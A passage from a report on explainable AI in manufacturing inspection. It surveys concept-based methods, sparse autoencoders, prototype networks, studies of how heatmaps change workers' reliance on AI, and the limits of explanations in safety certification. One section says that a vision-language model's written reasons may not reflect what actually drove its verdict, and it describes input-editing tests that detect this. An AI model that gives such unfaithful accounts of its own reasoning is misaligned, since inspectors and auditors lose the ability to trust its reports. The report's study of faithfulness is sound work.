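If there are two activations and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), a housing with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A housing with a gradient of (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2. If 80 of 100 rejected housings have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs, so it would still be 0.8 if all the sensitivities were a thousand times smaller. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes a later variant, Visual-TCAV,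 that also measures the size of the influence.

In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept were enough. But any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could estimate. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with captions of varying reliability. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and judged whether the caption or the rest of the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

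The repetitions don't test whether a vector represents only the concept it is labelled with. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues show that a vector can represent several concepts at once, which they call entanglement. In the earlier rework bench example, every photograph of a scratched housing also had a reflection on the rim. If the engineer takes her scratch pictures from the bench and her random pictures from the line, the vector points towards scratches and reflections together. A network that responds only to the reflection can then get a high TCAV score for "scratch" in all 500 repetitions. Photographing undamaged housings at the bench for comparison would largely solve this. In a skin cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison pictures can substantially change what a vector represents.

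A vector may also represent "scratch on the left" rather than just "scratch" if all the example scratches are on the left. Vectors for the same concept in different layers also don't have equivalent effects on the output. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using several layers, comparing vectors for related concepts and checking for dependence on position. They also make use of this dependence. With separate vectors for scratches on the left and on the right, an engineer can test whether the network treats both the same way.

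TCAV tests only the concepts that someone supplies. If the network relies on coolant smears but the engineer tests only scratches, reflections and pores, TCAV will not reveal that reliance. It can also misjudge a concept that the network does represent, because a flat boundary may not separate the activations with the concept from those without it, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out.

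### Bearing vibrations as concepts

For machine signals, it is less obvious what an example of a concept would be. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, solved this with physics. When a ball in a bearing rolls over a defect in the outer ring, it causes a small impact. The impacts recur at the frequency

BPFO = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) × cos α),

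where *n* is the number of balls, *f* the rotation frequency, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the bearing and α the contact angle. For a defect in the inner ring, the minus becomes a plus. With nine 8 mm balls in a 40 mm bearing that turns 30 times a second at a contact angle of zero, an outer defect causes 108 impacts a second and an inner one 162.

Decker and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Munich simulated one set of vibrations with impacts at the right frequency and another with impacts at random frequencies. Everything else varied in the same way in both sets, so the vector should represent only the frequency. This design avoids the rework-bench problem.

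Decker and colleagues then trained five network designs on real recordings from two public collections. On one collection, all five diagnosed the faults with high accuracy. But a linear classifier could clearly separate the simulated concepts in only two designs, DenseNet and ResNet, so they consider the TCAV scores reliable only for those two. The other three may have represented the frequency in a more complicated way or diagnosed the faults by other means. The idealised simulations may also have differed too much from the recordings used to train them. For DenseNet, large differences between the scores on one set of realistic damage suggested a flaw in the network that its accuracy alone would not have located.

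Decker and colleagues calculated their TCAV scores at the last layer before the output. If the output is a plain weighted sum of that layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every recording, so a single vector gives a score of either 0 or 1. An average score of 0.7 over their ten repetitions would then mean that seven of the ten vectors pointed in a direction that increases the output, not that the frequency mattered in 70% of the recordings.

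*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) uses software to find the concepts instead of asking an engineer for them. In networks that inspect fibreglass, the software found concepts that matched punctures, broken threads and binding problems. In networks for solar panels, it found concepts that matched foreign objects and broken or missing panels. It is encouraging that these concepts match what an inspector would look for, but the match alone shows only that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the network.

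### Concept relevance propagation

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) start from the network's own units. Their method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by keeping only the share of the output that passes through a chosen unit and setting the shares of the layer's other units to zero. This gives a separate heatmap for each unit, much as the virtual layer gave one for each frequency.

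Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to cracks and one to reflections, and the weld gets a score of 0.9.

| | Through the crack unit | Through the reflection unit | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright patch | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rest of the picture | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The ordinary heatmap marks the bright patch, which an inspector might take for evidence of a crack, but the separate columns show that five sixths of the patch's share passed through the reflection unit.

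The units in a real network have no names, so for each one Achtibat and colleagues select from a dataset the pictures in which the unit contributed most to the output, and crop them to the relevant part. A person then looks at the crops and decides what they have in common. CRP needs the network's weights and a collection of pictures, but no labelled concepts, and one explanation takes about as long as a backward pass. CRP also relies on LRP's assumptions, so a different propagation rule may give different shares.

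They select pictures by how much a unit contributes to the network's answer, because a unit can be active without affecting that answer. In a network that classifies everyday photographs, four units responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two units for round buttons counted in favour of the answer, one for laptop-style keys counted against it, and the fourth was active but contributed nothing.

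One unit may also respond to several patterns. Achtibat and colleagues found a unit that responded to the thin white lettering of watermarks, which the network used as evidence of a safe, a screw or a can opener. The same unit helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing it would remove both a spurious feature and a legitimate one. An inspection network might similarly have a unit that responds to both scratches and engraved serial numbers because both appear as thin bright lines.

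In a user study, participants judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a network's answer. Those using CRP recognised the influence in 89% of cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 73% of cases where it didn't. The corresponding figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50% for Integrated Gradients, which was no better than guessing. Yet participants using Integrated Gradients were the most confident, and those using CRP rated their explanations the least clear. All participants knew that the border was the feature to assess, so the study doesn't show that CRP would have led them to discover it.

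### SemanticLens

Inspecting crops for thousands of units takes a long time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automates this with a second network such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. For each unit, SemanticLens collects the crops that activate it most, converts each crop into a CLIP vector and averages the vectors. In the paper's tests, 30 crops per unit were enough. CLIP converts text into vectors of the same kind, so a user can type "scratch" and get the units whose vectors are most similar to the vector for that word. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, minus the unit's similarity to an empty text.

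For an audit, the user lists valid and spurious concepts. SemanticLens compares every unit with both lists and shows how much each unit contributes to the class. A person then inspects the units that match neither list. This is an advantage over TCAV because the unmatched units can reveal concepts the user left out. For the class "ox", they included units for palm trees and watermarks.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the suspicion with generated pictures that contained no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its five most likely answers for more than half of the pictures that combined a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person. They then examined 26 other classes, including "shovel" and "screwdriver", and found spurious or background features in every one.

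The quality of a label depends on the crops and the second network. If half of a unit's crops show scratches and half show fingerprints, the average of their vectors points between the two concepts. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the unit may get either label, or that of a third concept that lies between them. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP can rate two photographs as similar because of a printed logo, so serial numbers in the crops could affect the labels. CLIP was also trained on data from the internet, where close-ups of weld porosity are presumably rare. For a skin cancer network, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, and a factory might need a specialised version too.

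The skin cancer network also shows that finding the units for a spurious feature may not be enough to remove its influence. Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 of the 512 units in one layer, which responded to features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Accuracy on clean pictures improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the spurious features, evidently because the other units carried enough of the same information. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy by over 20% on pictures without melanoma. Only retraining on pictures with artificially added spurious features strongly reduced the sensitivity.

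### Feeding the concepts back

Herdt and Otero Baguer propose a direct test of whether a network uses the concepts extracted from it. They extract six concepts for a class, take one small crop for each and stack the six crops into a new picture. If the network uses these concepts, it should assign the new picture to that class.

The strictest version of the test takes the crops only from pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. For "basketball", these included pictures classified as a balloon, a racket and a wooden spoon. The network classified the stacked picture as intended for 71% of 1,000 classes when the concepts came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, and for 30% when they came from an earlier layer. The paper advises caution about trusting the explanation where the test fails.

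The pictures showed everyday objects, and a stack of six crops doesn't look like any real photograph. Still, an inspection team could use the idea with crops taken only from parts that passed and that an inspector confirmed as good. If the network rejects the stack, patterns that aren't defects are enough to trigger a rejection. The team would also need to test stacks of randomly chosen crops from good parts, to check that the stacking isn't the trigger.

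### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Because single units often carry several patterns, many researchers no longer treat the unit as the natural piece to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations *h* as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, the dictionary *D*. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × Σ|zₖ|,

where zₖ is the strength of pattern *k*. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes using many patterns.

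A layer with two activations shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) for a scratch, (0, 1) for a reflection and (0.6, 0.8) for an oil film, and a part produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). An oil film at strength 1 reproduces them exactly, but so does a scratch at 0.6 together with a reflection at 0.8. The penalty is 1 for the oil film and 1.4 for the scratch and reflection, so the autoencoder reports an oil film, even if the part is scratched and has no oil on it.

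In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the general problem identifiability, meaning that the method finds one workable decomposition, which may not be the one the network uses. They also list practical problems. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the patterns may never become active. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their patterns. A general pattern can also fail to activate when it should because a more specific one has taken its place. They recommend checking whether removing a pattern removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

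Circuit analysis looks for the chain of units or patterns that produces an output, usually by removing or replacing activations and recording what changes. Such a chain may cover only part of the calculation. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers replaced a large part of each layer in an 18-layer language model with readable patterns. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's for only about half of the texts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single text, but only by copying some values from the original and adding corrections for whatever the patterns failed to reproduce.

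Most of the evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from two families of language models. Barez and colleagues list the transfer to networks other than transformers as an open problem, and many inspection networks are convolutional. At least one industrial inspection method uses the same principle, since De Santis and colleagues' addition to PatchCore also breaks patches down into a few recurring patterns. According to the survey, simpler methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than a sparse autoencoder when the concept is known in advance, as when an engineer already suspects a particular feature.

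### Inspection models that write their own reasons

Vision-language models process images together with text and generate answers in words, so an inspector can ask why a weld failed. The answer might be "porosity near the end of the seam". The model generates this answer the same way as any other output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation behind the verdict. Barez and colleagues also point to recent work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in human language.

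Industrial benchmarks typically test these models on whether a part is defective, what kind of defect it has or where the defect lies, and compare their answers with ones that people have prepared. This measures whether the description fits the part. A model can get a perfect score for correctly describing pores even if its verdict depended on discolouration next to them.

To test whether a model's written reason explains its verdict, an engineer has to change the input. Suppose a model rejects 100 welds and gives porosity as the reason each time. The engineer edits the images, replacing the pores with sound metal from the same seam, and runs the model again. If it still rejects 90 of the welds, and an inspector finds no other defects in them, porosity wasn't necessary for most of the verdicts. She should also change things that aren't in the written reason, such as a label on the fixture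 or the wording of the question. If this reverses the verdict on many welds, the written reasons left out something that affected the verdicts.

### Networks built to be read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation that matched a network in every case would be equivalent to the network, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the inputs already have a meaning.

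A readable model is more promising for a few dozen sensors than for 150,000 pixel values, but even production records can be difficult. On the semiconductor line that Senoner and colleagues studied, a simple linear method assigned no influence to the etching step, which had the largest effect in their experiment. This is one case, and a better readable model might have detected that effect.

For images, one option is a prototype network, which compares patches of a new picture with a small set of stored patches from training pictures and computes its score as a weighted sum of the similarities. If a weld patch has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored crack with a weight of 2, the crack adds 1.8 to the score. The network actually calculates its score this way, so the sum faithfully explains how the similarities produce the score. But it doesn't explain the similarities, which come from the layers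 of a deep network, as they do in PatchCore. An inspector who sees two patches side by side assumes the network matched them because of the crack, when it may have matched their brightness. Changing the brightness of one patch and recomputing the similarity would show whether it did.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts, such as crack, pore and reflection, then computes its decision from these estimates alone. An inspector who sees that a supposed crack is a reflection can correct the estimate, which changes the decision. Barez and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy when the list leaves out something relevant. This is a serious limitation in a factory, where nobody can list every defect in advance. Newer versions recover accuracy by also using information outside the list, so their decisions no longer rest on the named concepts alone.

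Readable networks also take more work to build. Achtibat and colleagues note that these networks need special designs, data, labels or training procedures. Kim and colleagues add that switching may be expensive for anyone whose existing network already works well. A plant would have to weigh this against the cost of testing explanations for its existing network.

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, an announcement from November 2026, describes a project funded by the United States Department of Energy that combines both kinds of system. Neural networks will detect cracks, pores and other weld defects at a company in Pennsylvania, and a knowledge graph, a web of linked engineering facts, will connect each defect with possible causes. If the network detects porosity, the system can follow the links to the electrode's travel speed or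 the voltage and suggest an adjustment, which a person then assesses. A second case study is about rebalancing an assembly line at General Motors. The announcement gives plans but no results.

The graph can explain the step from "porosity" to "travel speed too high", which an engineer can check and correct, but not why the network reported porosity. If the network has mistaken specks of dirt for pores, the system will still give an orderly justification for changing a correct speed.

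Training can also attach the wrong names to the concepts. Suppose a plant scraps any weld with a crack or pores, and has recorded only whether each weld was scrapped. A network that swaps the two names still gets every decision right, but the graph then recommends the remedy for porosity on cracked welds. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* provides tests for it. Separate labels for cracks and pores would prevent the swap, but someone has to examine the welds to write them. According to the Penn State team, the experienced welders who could do this are retiring.

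## Do workers make better decisions when they see explanations?

An unfaithful explanation may still help someone decide whether to accept a network's answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights. To test whether real explanations improve decisions, researchers give people the same task with and without them and count the mistakes.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The most relevant experiment, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser et al., 2024), took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The participants were 48 employees who knew the products and had 13.8 years of work experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of the same 200 printed circuit boards and approve or reject each board. Of these boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component.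 Three of the researchers also worked on the semiconductor study.

All 48 participants saw a reference picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They randomly assigned 26 participants to also see a heatmap of the suspicious areas and 22 to work without one.

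Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The two right-hand columns show the average number of boards per worker, calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards approved (of 28) | 2 | about 5 | about 2 |
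| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 3 | about 8 | under 1 |
| Correct AI verdicts overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | – | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing workers down. Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI alone because they overruled about 13 of its 195 correct verdicts, while workers with heatmaps overruled about 3. Nearly all of the benefit came from this difference, because the AI made only five mistakes and workers with only the score already corrected most of them.

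Workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all of the AI's mistakes, which saved good boards from being scrapped. But they still approved about as many defective boards as the AI did. Since they caught nearly all the defects the AI missed, most of the defective boards they approved must have been ones it had flagged.

### Pointing or explaining

In this experiment, Senoner and colleagues used a detector based on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are, instead of a neural network. It compared each new picture with pictures of faultless boards. The heatmap marked the pixels that differed most, so it was probably close to what the detector's score measured. A post-hoc heatmap of a neural network, such as one from Grad-CAM, might not have helped the workers as much.

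The experiment isolates the effect of adding the heatmap, because both groups had the same pictures, scores and time limit. The main analysis excludes six people who ran out of time, five of them in the group without heatmaps. The difference between the groups is still 8.1 points when all 56 original participants are included, so the exclusions don't explain the result.

It is less clear why the heatmap helped. Workers may have understood better what the score was based on, or the coloured patch may simply have shown them where to look. Someone with five seconds to check a board full of components gains a lot from knowing which one to compare with the reference picture. A patch in the right place would help with this even if the AI had based its score on something else.

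Showing a third group marks in the same places from a source unrelated to the score, such as circles drawn by a colleague, could have separated the two effects. If that group had done equally well, the heatmap's benefit would have come from showing workers where to look. Telling one group that the AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards would also have been useful, since this alone might have stopped workers from overruling it so often.

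Senoner and colleagues also gave an online version of the task to 430 laypeople. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for those without AI, 81.4% for those who saw the score and 87.6% for those who saw the score and heatmap. The researchers had expected experts to benefit by comparing the explanation with their knowledge of the product. Laypeople have no such knowledge, but the heatmap helped them almost as much as it helped the factory workers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from showing people where to look. All three lay groups also did worse than the AI alone, so they would have made fewer mistakes by copying its predictions.

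### Following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The heatmaps at Siemens reduced both. In a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of a real neural network, and some also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists who saw them followed the network's correct verdicts more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled its wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%).

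The drop in overruling wrong verdicts may be chance, since the network made only five mistakes and the paper reports no significance test. If the drop is real, the heatmaps made radiologists more willing to follow the network whether it was right or wrong, which helps only while the network is right often enough. At these rates, if the network is right on 90 of 100 pictures, the heatmaps prevent about nine mistakes and cause about one. If the pictures change and it is right on only 40, they prevent and cause about four each.

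The most direct industrial evidence of over-reliance comes from a simulated chocolate factory. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), people looked for faults in moulds of chocolate with the help of an image classifier and highlights. The highlights made people faster and improved their performance when the fault was highlighted. But when a highlight marked an intact area while the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often.

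The journal version, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), adds that people differed widely. It concludes that explanations can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis.

Misplaced highlights aren't rare, as the weld-seam heatmaps showed. A misplaced highlight could alert an engineer to a possible problem with the network, but it would lead an inspector on the production line to look in the wrong place.

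*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found that they can improve users' performance but quite often have no effect or even reduce it. Heatmaps helped less often with tasks about the image, which include most inspection work, than with tasks about the AI.

Most of the newer evidence comes from outside industry. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right in 75% of trials, so always following it would have been the correct response 75% of the time. People who received only an overall recommendation followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials. With more detailed advice and explanations in words, this rose to 66.9%. The increase came from people following the AI more often, as they became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

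Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, found that explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice in five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human resources employees. People also struggle to recognise wrong advice when they see no explanations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions for questions on which it had low confidence adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones.

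According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press report, the least experienced radiologists followed manipulated AI output 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% of the time with them. But across all experience levels, about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that explanations and showing the AI's uncertainty had both positive and negative effects, although 76 of 87 studies that compared people alone with people using AI reported that the AI helped.

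The results at Siemens and in the chocolate factory are compatible. Explanations seem to change how much people follow an AI more reliably than they improve people's judgement of it. The Siemens workers without heatmaps had followed a good AI too little, so they had much to gain from following it more. In a factory where staff already approve nearly everything the system approves, they follow the AI too much, and a heatmap might make that worse.

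### Who needs which explanation

In five seconds, a line worker can compare a marked spot with a reference picture, but she can't consider which baseline the method used or how it filled in the missing pixels. A mark that is usually in the right place helps her, as long as she knows it may be wrong. The pace of the line matters too. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* treats periodic tray checks and continuous conveyor monitoring as separate cases, which makes sense because someone checking a tray can pause over a doubtful part.

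A process engineer investigating a series of rejects may have hours or days. She can use grouped heatmaps from hundreds of parts, check plant records, and change an input to see how the network's output responds. If an attribution points to the wrong sensor, she runs an unnecessary test but can recover from the mistake. A line worker has no time for a test, so a misplaced highlight can lead directly to a defective part reaching the customer.

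An auditor needs to know how the system performs over thousands of parts, including those it passed, and which version of the network made each decision. The auditor also needs the results of faithfulness tests, and records of how often workers overruled the system and how often they were right to do so.

In *Explainable AI*, Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues criticise much of the research for not specifying whom an explanation is for. They say an engineer may want to understand the algorithm, while managers want to know why they should take a particular decision. They also ask whether explainability drives companies to adopt AI. They argue from earlier literature and include no survey, so they can't measure the effect, but they give reasons to doubt that explainability helps everywhere.

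According to Dvorak and colleagues, explanations can help when transparency requirements delay the adoption of AI. Many companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, face more basic obstacles, such as a lack of skills or good data. Explanations may also matter little where nobody interacts with the AI or has time to read the explanations.

EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of a European research project with 15 partners and eight use cases that ran from 2022 to 2025, presents a more positive view of adoption. The project gives different people explanations at different stages. While a model is in training, machine-learning experts and plant specialists see explanations with its outputs and correct the model. Plant specialists then check whether the model has learned the right concepts or a misleading bias. Once it is in use, operators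 view its results on a dashboard and send feedback. For complex models, retraining on this feedback can take hours or days, so an operator who corrects an error may see it again several times during the same shift.

The guidebook also warns that designers treat the AI and its explanation as separate, but operators often don't. An operator may therefore judge a network by the quality of its heatmaps, and so lose confidence in a good network or give credit to a poor one. The Siemens questionnaire results are consistent with this. Workers with heatmaps rated the AI's performance, compared with their expectations, at 6.08 out of 7 on average, while workers without them rated it at 5.00, although both groups saw the same verdicts.

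The EXPLAIN Project advises developers to align explanations with users' mental models, partly to improve trust. It surely helps to use familiar units and the operators' own names for valves. But if developers adjust an explanation until it highlights what operators expect, they make it more plausible and possibly less faithful to the network. Operators would then be less likely to notice when the network relies on something odd.

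### Ceramic inspection at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States is introducing a system that lets staff compare the AI's findings with the original image. Buntz (2026) reports in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* that inspectors used to spend up to an hour at a microscope checking each ceramic component for nuclear weapons for fine cracks, chips and voids. The new system takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior. A detector of the same general type as PatchCore then searches these images for unusual patches.

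A web app shows the raw image beside the anomaly overlay. This is useful because the overlay's colours can hide details the operator needs to judge. The operator can zoom in, take measurements, and confirm, override or label each finding. If neither the AI nor the operator can identify an anomaly, staff remove the part for manual examination or engineering review.

The app lists the findings with the highest anomaly scores first. This saves time on bad parts, since one clear crack is enough for a rejection. But the operator may never reach a crack with a low score, because it appears far down the list. Operators who can override the AI are therefore better able to correct its false alarms than its missed defects. Adding a few randomly chosen low-scoring images to each operator's list would catch some of the missed defects and help estimate how many there are.

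Sandia's goal is to find more than 99% of defects and reduce inspection from an hour to minutes. Jesse Adamczyk, who leads the project, says manual visual inspection in industry is around 80% effective and blames fatigue. He also says that training has dropped from as much as two years to about a week, but people with a week's training may be worse at recognising when the overlay is wrong.

For rare defects, the team makes its own examples, sometimes by hitting a part with a hammer. It uses them to validate the detector, but could also use them to test the operators. Adamczyk thinks Sandia might eventually stop using human reviewers if the results are consistently good. To decide this, Sandia would need to know how many of the AI's errors the operators correct and how many new ones they introduce.

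### What a trial should measure

Before it buys a system, a factory can run a trial to count how many of the AI's mistakes workers correct and how many new ones they introduce. At Siemens, workers who saw only the AI's score corrected about 4.3 of its five mistakes on average but introduced 12.7 new ones, a net loss of 8.4 correct decisions. Workers with heatmaps corrected 4.8 and introduced 2.7, a net gain of 2.1. The trial should count missed defects and false alarms separately, because the net gain at Siemens came from rejecting fewer good boards.

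Five wrong verdicts are too few to show how people handle different kinds of AI error. A trial could add parts that the AI is known to misjudge, including some with a highlight in the wrong place. If there are too many of these, workers will notice and check more carefully than usual, so it may be better to spread them over several shifts. This would also show whether people stay attentive for longer than the 35 minutes tested at Siemens. The share of defective parts should be realistic too. It was 14% in the Siemens experiment, more than inspectors normally encounter, and people who rarely see a defect may search less thoroughly.

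Measured time should include all the work the explanation adds, such as opening the overlay, handling false alarms and sending doubtful parts for review. An average per part can hide a few long interruptions, and these may stop the line.

Workers' reported trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. The median error rate at Siemens was five times lower with heatmaps, but agreement with "I can trust the Artificial Intelligence System" hardly differed, at 5.04 out of 7 with heatmaps and 4.86 without. Workers who had received only a number still gave an average of 4.59 out of 7 to the statement that the system provided clear explanations. Dvorak and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that explained nothing produced about as much trust as real ones. A factory could give such empty explanations to one group in its own trial, to check whether real ones reduce errors or only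 reassure people.

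## Can an explanation count as evidence that a system is safe?

A trial with a few hundred parts can show whether explanations reduce mistakes, because those mistakes are fairly common. But dangerous failures have to be so rare that a few hundred cases may not include any. Suppose a camera system stops a press when someone reaches into it. The system's manufacturer has to show that the network almost never misses a hand, and may want to support this with heatmaps that all highlight hands.

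### What a safety function has to show

Stopping the press is a safety function, meaning it exists to prevent or limit harm. To approve it, an engineer needs a limit on how often it fails dangerously under stated conditions, for example "in normal hall lighting, with bare or gloved hands, the system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 hands".

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual procedure under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers list the situations that could injure someone and assess how dangerous each one is. They use additional methods for the most dangerous ones to avoid systematic errors, which are design flaws that recur under the same conditions. They also calculate whether the probability of failure from random faults, such as a component burning out, stays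 below a permitted maximum. An independent body then checks that the manufacturer has met the requirements.

When a network fails to detect a hand in a picture, the error is systematic, because the same picture always gets the same score. But nobody can list all the pictures that cause this error, so engineers have to estimate how often they occur.

If the system misses a hand with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs so many successful tests that a system right at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

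0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests is three divided by the limit.

| Tests without a failure | Failure probability supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | below 3 in 100 |
| 300 | below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |

If the tests include one miss, the manufacturer needs about 47,400 tests to make the same claim. The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but if they all show the same hand, they count as far fewer than 30,000 tests.

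A hundred convincing heatmaps don't establish an upper limit on a network's failure rate. If the hundred decisions they explain were all correct, those decisions support a failure probability below 3%, with or without the heatmaps. A heatmap of a hand that the network detected also can't show whether the network would detect a hand in a dark glove.

A single bad heatmap can be much more useful. Suppose one highlights the yellow cuff of the company jacket, and everyone in the 30,000 tests wore that jacket. If 1 in 200 people who reach into the press in normal use is a visitor without a jacket, and the network misses half of them, it misses 1 in 400 hands, which is 25 times the limit. The arithmetic was right, but the tests didn't include people without the jacket. The heatmap doesn't prove that the network needs the cuff, but it gives the engineer a reason to repeat the tests without the jacket.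 Kauffmann and colleagues' discovery that an anomaly detector relied on fine noise was useful in the same way, because they then knew which change to the pictures to try.

One of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed named two assumptions that have made conventional safety software easier to test. The first is that a test on one input also covers a whole class of similar inputs. The second is that a competent programmer doesn't write software that fails in completely unpredictable ways. Neither is safe to assume for a neural network. An explanation could in principle restore the first assumption. If engineers knew that the network responded only to the shape of a hand, a test with one glove colour would cover all colours. But to know that, they would need a faithful description of the network across all inputs, and a heatmap describes only one decision.

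### Uses that certification experts accept and reject

Fresz and colleagues, who work at two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Stuttgart, interviewed 15 people from January to March 2024. All had some experience of both certification and AI, and most had extended knowledge of explanation methods. The table lists the main uses the interviewees considered promising or unpromising.

| High potential | Low potential |
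|---|---|
| Letting developers check whether a model is plausible | Giving assurances that an AI system is safe |
| Finding errors and biases | Explaining outputs to lay users |
| Understanding the data better | Explaining processes that are very complex or poorly understood |
| Helping AI experts and domain experts communicate | Solving the problem of certification as a whole |

The interviewees disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, either because regulators can set thresholds for a system's performance or because explanations of complex systems can't be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that finds defects early. Even they saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside tests, formal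 verification (mathematical proof of particular properties) and human inspectors.

Almost all of them doubted that anyone can measure explainability, at least without user studies. That is too pessimistic about faithfulness, since deletion tests and direct changes to the input do produce numbers, though the numbers depend on choices such as what replaces the deleted input. Their doubt is a fair objection to a certificate that would have to state how much explainability is enough.

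Two interviewees raised what seems to me the hardest problem for an auditor.

Certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assumed that the evidence is correct. But an explanation may misrepresent how the network reached its decision, even if the manufacturer is honest. So either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to know enough about the explanation methods to judge them. A manufacturer can also make explanations look harmless, so an auditor has to check the network's behavior independently.

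Judging by the interviewees' practice, the field is far from having a standard procedure. They often chose methods that were easy to install. SHAP was common for this reason, even though they doubted its reliability. Some projects failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them, and some methods gave results that nobody could reproduce.

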